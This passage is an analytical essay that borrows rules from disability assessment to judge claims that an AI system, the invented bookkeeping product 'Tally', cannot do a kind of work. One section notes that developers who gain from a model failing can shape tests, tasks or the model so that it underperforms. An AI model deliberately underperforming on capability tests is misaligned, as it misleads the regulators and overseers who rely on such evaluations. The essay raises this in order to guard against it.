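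This result counts anyone who earned more than $1,000 in a year as employed, so it doesn't show that 28% of the awards on the margin were mistakes. Without the awards, the share earning above the government's threshold for substantial work would have risen by only 19 points. Average earnings would have risen by $3,781 a year, far less than these people had earned before they became disabled. Some of them could have worked, but not all of those could have done enough to fall outside the legal definition of disability.

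The estimate may also understate what applicants could originally do. They have to stop substantial work to apply and stay below the threshold during appeals, so some may lose skills or contacts while they wait. The estimate applies only to people on the margin, so it doesn't measure how much the 57% who would always receive benefits could have worked.

Other researchers have found similar effects by other methods. French and Song used differences between the judges who hear appeals and estimated that employment would have been 26 percentage points higher without benefits. Chen and van der Klaauw used the jumps in the grid at ages 45, 50 and 55. Their preferred estimate is that older people who qualified partly because of their age, education or experience would have been 20 percentage points more likely to work if they had been denied at the first decision.

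### A test of the wrong abilities

The Australian figures concern a different kind of mistake, in which an insurer may apply its rule correctly but the rule doesn't match the policy's purpose. ASIC collected 2016 and 2017 claims data from seven insurers that sold total and permanent disability cover, which pays a lump sum to people who will probably never work again.

| Test | Share of finalised claims | Share of these claims that insurers declined |
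|---|---|---|
| Any occupation | 91% | 12% |
| Own occupation | 5% | 14% |
| Activities of daily living or working | 3% | 60% |
| Other, such as ability to do housework | 1% | 40% |

Most people get cover automatically through their pension fund and don't choose the activities test. The policy applies the test if they are casual workers, work too few hours, have been out of work for some months or have a job that the insurer considers risky. People under this test generally pay the same premium as those with the broader cover.

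The gap in decline rates is widest for conditions that rarely stop people from feeding or dressing themselves. Insurers declined 77% of mental illness claims under the activities test, compared with 15% under all other tests. For disorders of the muscles and joints, the figures were 71% and 13%. The mix of conditions was similar under the activities test and the other tests, so the activities test's higher decline rate wasn't merely the result of more mental illness claims.

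ASIC's figures don't establish that every declined claimant was unable to work. Insurers declined some claims for other reasons, such as the person not being insured when the disability began. One of the seven insurers couldn't supply any data on the activities test, and another couldn't supply it for its largest pension fund. The rates varied from 15% at one insurer to 79% at another, partly because policies required different numbers of activities and defined them differently.

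A declined rate doesn't measure how strict a test is. The own-occupation test is easier to meet, but insurers declined a slightly higher share of own-occupation claims than any-occupation claims, probably because different people hold the two kinds of policy and bring different claims. The difference between 60% and 12% is much harder to explain this way, especially since the gap is largest for mental illness, which the activities test usually doesn't measure.

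In 2021 ASIC reviewed how nine insurers had responded, and reported progress but also remaining gaps.

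## Which rules of disability assessment can be used for AI, and which cannot?

An insurer that asks whether the surgeon could teach and a firm that asks whether Tally could at least write letters both want to know how far a failure extends. Researchers have connected disability assessment with AI evaluation at least once, though only in passing. In a 2021 chapter for the OECD, Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, proposed comparing AI with people by going through the work that people do. Their method has four steps:

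1. Choose a catalogue that describes occupations both by their tasks and by the abilities they require. Dorsey and Oppler suggest O\*NET.
2. Pick one occupation from each of O\*NET's 23 job families, or from each of its 16 broader career clusters, and choose occupations that have a licensing or certification exam.
3. Have computer scientists, psychologists who study work and people who do the job judge together what AI can do. They judge exam questions and tasks from the chosen occupations, and also general abilities and skills that many occupations share.
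4. Work out which parts of each occupation AI could take over or help with, and check whether the general judgments lead to the same conclusions as the specific ones.

The check in the last step deals with a trade-off between job detail and generality. A mechanic's exam may include a question about what causes a flapping sound near the front of an engine. Experts can judge fairly concretely whether AI could answer it, but that judgment doesn't help them assess AI's ability in nursing. If every one of nearly 1,000 occupations had a 160-question exam, experts would have to make about 160,000 judgments, and even 16 occupations would require 2,560. O\*NET's general lists contain only 52 abilities, 35 skills and 33 areas of knowledge, and a judgment about one of these applies to every job that needs it. But a system that reasons well in general may still be unable to diagnose an engine.

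Dorsey and Oppler acknowledge that experts could agree with each other and still be wrong. Finding out requires comparing their judgments with how AI systems actually perform in those occupations.

They suggest adding activities of daily living, such as dressing, to the list, and write that the US Social Security Administration uses these activities to determine whether someone can work. This overstates the activities' role in the agency's five-step test, and they are a poor guide to whether someone can work. The National Academies' *Functional Assessment for Adults with Disabilities* (2019) reviewed 15 common tests of daily activities and found no support for a link between specific measures and the ability to work, with one partial exception in a study of 20 people with schizophrenia. Failing at these activities is more informative than succeeding, because people who can't get out of bed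 or dress without help will probably need a lot of assistance to work.

For AI, even the inference from failure breaks down. Tally can't put on a shirt, and this has no bearing on its bookkeeping.

### What happened when experts rated AI on occupational tasks

In 2022, the OECD tried out part of the occupational approach. *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, published by the OECD, describes how 12 computer scientists rated whether AI could do 13 tasks from German and US exams for six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. They rated each task from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it").

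The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. On four of the 13 tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts leaned towards thinking AI could do it, and on five, at least seven leaned towards thinking it couldn't. They were split on the other four. Experts also differed in their overall confidence, with one averaging 30% across the 13 tasks and another 73%.

Some of the disagreement came from the task descriptions. One task asked for a 3D computer model of a part but didn't specify the part, so the experts had to guess. The experts mostly gave higher ratings to tasks with short descriptions. They gave AI a 35% chance of doing a manicure, which had a short description, and a 19% chance of doing a chemical hair wave, which had a long one. The manicure may be easier, or its short description may have left out the difficult parts.

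In a second study that September, the experts rated nine of the tasks again, this time by separate capabilities such as dexterity or understanding language. They found the categories vague and the scale confusing, and many answered "Don't know". The results matched the first study's for some tasks but not others. The OECD concluded that rating AI on a work task requires judging every capability the task needs as well as their combination, and decided to look for other uses for the tasks.

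These ratings were made before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show what current AI can do. But suitable judges are still hard to find. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, point out that people who know a job rarely know enough about AI, and people who know AI rarely know enough about the job. Some of the OECD's computer scientists admitted they were unfamiliar with metalwork and cosmetology. Averaging many ratings reduces random errors, but it can't make up for knowledge that all the experts lack.

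The OECD has since developed the occupational part of the idea much further. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the levels that current AI reaches on the OECD's nine capability scales with the levels that occupations require. A small gap means AI is close to meeting an occupation's requirements. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the measure covers about 900 occupations, and bookkeeping clerks have a gap at or near zero.

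This index would lead someone to expect Tally to do well, but it describes AI in general, and only on nine broad scales. A particular product may fall short of the general level or fail at something the scales don't measure. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada use another indirect method, in which language models compare over 19,000 descriptions of occupational tasks with 338 AI capabilities. Both methods can suggest which work to test but can't replace testing.

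The comparisons from here on are proposals made here, not findings from that literature, and nobody has tried them out.

### Own occupation and any occupation

A claim that an AI system can't do one task family resembles an own-occupation test, although an occupation usually contains several families. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, closes the month and writes to clients. Insurers deal with this by asking whether someone can perform the occupation's "material and substantial duties", and evaluators can do the same. If the accountancy firm decides before testing that closing the month is essential, failure at that alone disqualifies Tally as a bookkeeper. Under the "each and every duty" wording, Tally would be disqualified only if it failed at every duty, so entering a single kind of invoice correctly would be enough to avoid disqualification.

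A person's own occupation is on record. For Tally, the closest equivalent is the work its maker sells it to do. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, so the evaluator has to choose a family of tasks and state which one it is.

For broader claims, the useful part of an any-occupation test is the requirement that the policy state the range of occupations. Similarly, anyone who claims that "AI can't do office work" should list the task families they mean.

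Evaluators shouldn't copy the pass mark from disability assessment, however. Under an any-occupation test, a person who can do one suitable occupation isn't disabled. By that standard, an AI system that can do filing but fails at the other nineteen families of office work would pass, even though it is generally incapable, meaning that it fails at nearly all families in the domain.

A disability claim also concerns one person, who must be able to do all the duties of the other job. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, warns that when people say AI can do both A and B, they often mean that one system does A and another does B. This was more common in 2021 than it is now, but it's still a good reason to test the same version of the same system on every task family in the claim.

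### From functions to jobs

Residual functional capacity and an ADeLe profile have the same purpose, since assessors compare each with the demands of various kinds of work. The National Academies' *Measuring Functional Capacity and Work Requirements* (1999) argues that work ability depends on both the person and the job, because nobody can judge fitness for a job without knowing what it requires.

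Disability researchers use some of the same mathematics as AI evaluators. The Work Disability Functional Assessment Battery, which the Social Security Administration developed with the US National Institutes of Health, uses item response theory. A computer picks questions from a bank of over 300 based on the person's earlier answers, and the assessment takes about 15 to 20 minutes.

According to the National Academies, failing a test of one function can be evidence of inability, but passing it doesn't show that someone can do a job, because jobs require people to combine functions in the right order and over a long time. The example of AI and dosage charts shows the same asymmetry. Putka and colleagues similarly criticize research on AI and work because most of it adds up scores for separate tasks and so misses how the tasks depend on one another.

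Inferring job performance from separate functions is less reliable for AI than for people. Epoch AI found fairly strong correlations between benchmarks, which suggests that AI abilities go together to some extent, as people's do. The bigger difference is that an assessor can safely leave less untested with AI. Hernández-Orallo notes that employers assessing people take many abilities for granted, such as understanding an order from the boss. Job descriptions rarely list these abilities because nearly every applicant has them. An AI system might meet every listed demand and still fail because it doesn't notice that two invoices are copies of each other. Some of the OECD's experts likewise said that job analyses written for people might not be enough for AI.

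The way psychologists group human abilities may not apply to AI. Hernández-Orallo points out that psychologists may put two quite different processes under one ability only because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. If a machine can be good at one without being good at the other, a low score on a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

A missing function may also matter less for AI, because it may be easy to work around. A human bookkeeper who can't read print will struggle with paper invoices, but a shop can send an AI bookkeeper the same figures as a data file. US officials ignore such adjustments when they assess a person's capacity for work. An AI evaluator should ignore them only when the claim is about a product that customers can't adjust. If the claim is about what the underlying model can do, the evaluator should test the model with the data file.

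### Sustained work and repeated runs

Social Security's full-week standard keeps assessors from relying on a single good performance. NOSSCR's *Assessment of work related functional abilities is important in disability determination* gives the example of one successful lift. Repeated runs serve a similar purpose for AI. Software doesn't get tired, but it may answer the same question differently each time, and in long tasks it may lose track of earlier material or build on its own mistakes.

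The imaginary shop from the discussion of coverage has 100 bookkeeping tasks a month. If a system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of finishing the month without an error. At 95%, the chance is 0.6%. An evaluator should therefore test each task several times on its own, and also have the system do a whole month in one run, because an early error can affect later work.

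Under UK disability guidance, an ability doesn't count if a person can use it only once. That rule is sensible for assessing whether a model can do bookkeeping. It would be dangerous to use it to claim that a model can't write working malware, because an attacker who can try a thousand times may need only one success.

### How long a verdict lasts

The US twelve-month rule often relies on a forecast. Doctors can usually make one about a permanent tremor, but a similar forecast about an AI product would be little more than a guess, because its maker may replace the model next week.

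AI evaluation rules should specify a time period, as disability rules do, but a finding that an AI system can't do a task should expire on a set date, or after any relevant change, unless new tests confirm it. A US disability award, by contrast, generally continues until the government finds that the person has improved. An expired finding about AI may still suggest what to test first.

The OECD argues that a framework based on human abilities will stay useful because those abilities are relatively fixed. A stable framework makes it easier to compare ratings from different years, but the ratings themselves go out of date just as quickly.

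### Education, experience and preparation

The phrase "education, training and experience" in any-occupation policies has no clear equivalent for AI. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020) says that knowledge and experience aren't appropriate properties of AI, and uses 14 cognitive abilities to link work tasks to benchmarks. The claim about knowledge seems too strong for today's language models, which contain a great deal of it.

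But even if we count a model's training as its education, the phrase has a purpose in an insurance policy that doesn't apply to AI. It protects a surgeon from being told to sell tickets, or to spend years retraining before she can earn a living. A bookkeeping program doesn't need protection from being reassigned to filing, and its maker might retrain it in a few weeks and send the result to every customer at once. The age categories in the US vocational grid have no use here for similar reasons.

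Evaluators of AI can borrow one question from disability assessment, which is how much preparation to allow before judging that someone can't do the work. The OECD told its experts to allow "reasonable advance preparation" of existing techniques, but they still made different assumptions about whether to imagine a general system or one that engineers had built for the task. Dorsey and Oppler's version is better because it has experts judge what AI could do with a specified amount of resources. An evaluator could specify "as sold", "after two days' work on the prompt" or "after further training on 1,000 ledgers", and each might lead to a different verdict.

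### Who benefits from a failed test

Benefit claimants are paid only if they show incapacity, so assessors look for signs that claimants are holding back, but they have no reliable way to detect this. *Functional capacity evaluations* (FCEs) test how well people can do the physical tasks that jobs require, and *Practical Aspects of FCE* (2022) describes judging sincerity of effort from the results as problematic.

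A developer who wants to avoid restrictions on a model also benefits if it fails. The incentive is reversed when the developer wants to sell the model, as Tally's maker does. Unlike a claimant, the developer can, for example, choose the tasks, run the tests and retrain the model beforehand. Dorsey and Oppler note that work psychologists distinguish what people can do from what they will do, and a developer can change either in a model.

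It makes sense to borrow the rule that whoever benefits from a finding of inability has to prove it, as US disability applicants must in the first four steps of their assessment. At step 5 the burden of proof shifts to the agency, but it shouldn't shift to the regulator when a developer claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer controls the model and most of the evidence, so the regulator might not have enough access to prove the danger.

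### A sequence of questions

An evaluator can apply the usable rules in a fixed order, as the US government does when it assesses disability, and stop once one of them settles the claim.

| Question | Nearest idea in disability assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the test cause any of the failures? | Capacity in a standard environment |
| 2. Does the system still fail at the same family, on new tasks and repeated runs? | Own occupation, sustained work |
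| 3. Does it fail at other families with the same demands? | Residual functional capacity, compared with other work |
| 4. Does it fail at families with different demands? | Any occupation within a stated range |
| 5. How much of the domain did the tests cover, and how long does the result count? | The range of occupations, duration and review |
| 6. What exactly does the verdict claim? | The definition of disability in the policy |

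Suppose the accountancy firm works through these questions with version 2.1 of Tally in September 2026. All the results are invented.

The firm first repairs the software that cut off five invoices and reruns those tasks. Tally gets one of them right, which brings its score to seven out of forty.

To answer the second question, the firm draws sixty new bookkeeping tasks at random from last year's ledgers. Tally completes nine, so its true success rate is probably between 7% and 27%. The firm also picks ten of the tasks that Tally failed and has Tally try each one four more times. Tally succeeds in only two of these forty runs, so most of its failures are stable. A firm that only wanted to know whether to buy Tally for bookkeeping could stop here.

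To get an idea of what is going wrong, the firm reads the 51 failed tasks. In 44 of them, a figure in Tally's work didn't match the document it came from. The firm suspects that Tally is bad at carrying figures from one document to another. It divides office work into the same twenty families and rates how much each relies on this skill. Five rely on it heavily, including bookkeeping. The firm tests Tally on twenty tasks from each of the other four, and twenty from each of five families drawn at random from the remaining fifteen.

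The firm counts a family as a failure if Tally passes five or fewer of the twenty tasks, and as a success if it passes fifteen or more. Anything in between is undecided. A system with a true success rate of one half would pass five or fewer only about 2% of the time, and fifteen or more about as often.

| Family | Relies on carried figures | Tasks passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Yes | 9 of 60 | Fails |
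| Payroll | Yes | 3 of 20 | Fails |
| Expense claims | Yes | 4 of 20 | Fails |
| Stock records | Yes | 2 of 20 | Fails |
| Budget reports | Yes | 9 of 20 | Undecided |
| Correspondence | No | 18 of 20 | Succeeds |
| Scheduling | No | 17 of 20 | Succeeds |
| Filing | No | 19 of 20 | Succeeds |
| Minutes of meetings | No | 16 of 20 | Succeeds |
| Travel booking | No | 8 of 20 | Undecided |

The failure is therefore wider than bookkeeping but much narrower than office work. The firm has tested ten of the twenty families, or 50% if all count equally. Tally succeeds at four, and would succeed at sixteen if it also succeeded at the two undecided families and all ten untested ones. If it failed at all twelve, it would fail at sixteen in total, still fewer than the eighteen that general incapacity requires. So the firm can reject "Tally is generally incapable of office work" without testing the rest.

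The verdict might then read: "In September 2026, version 2.1 of Tally completed fewer than half of the tasks in bookkeeping, payroll, expense claims and stock records. It completed more than half in correspondence, scheduling, filing and minutes. Results for budget reports and travel booking were inconclusive, and we did not test the other ten families of office work. We tested Tally as sold, with thirty minutes and one attempt per task. Tally should be tested again after any change to the model, harness or tools, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest."

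"Completed more than half" is a low standard. Meeting it is enough to refute general incapacity, but not to justify letting Tally write to clients unsupervised. The verdict also leaves out the explanation about carried figures because the firm only suspects it so far.

### How the sequence could mislead

Suppose Tally's harness passes on only the first fifty rows of a spreadsheet. The firm might miss this at the first question because, unlike half an invoice, a spreadsheet that stops after a complete row looks finished. Ledgers, payrolls, expense lists and stock lists often have hundreds of rows, while letters and calendars don't involve long spreadsheets. Tally would add up the rows it received and enter the wrong total in the next document. The firm could then get the same results as in the table, even though the model is good at carrying figures.

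In that case, the third question makes the mistake worse, because failures in payroll and stock records seem to confirm that Tally lacks an ability when they come from the same fault. The verdict would still be true of Tally as sold, but a firm that believed the explanation would wrongly expect Tally to fail at a payroll for six people and to succeed at sorting a mailing list of 2,000 addresses. The firm might also expect the weakness to last for years, when Tally's maker could fix it in an afternoon.

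The firm can test the two explanations separately. It gives Tally twenty tasks with short spreadsheets that require it to carry figures, and twenty with long spreadsheets in which it only has to look up an entry near the end. If Tally passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones, the firm should report the fault to Tally's maker and start again from the first question once the fault is fixed.
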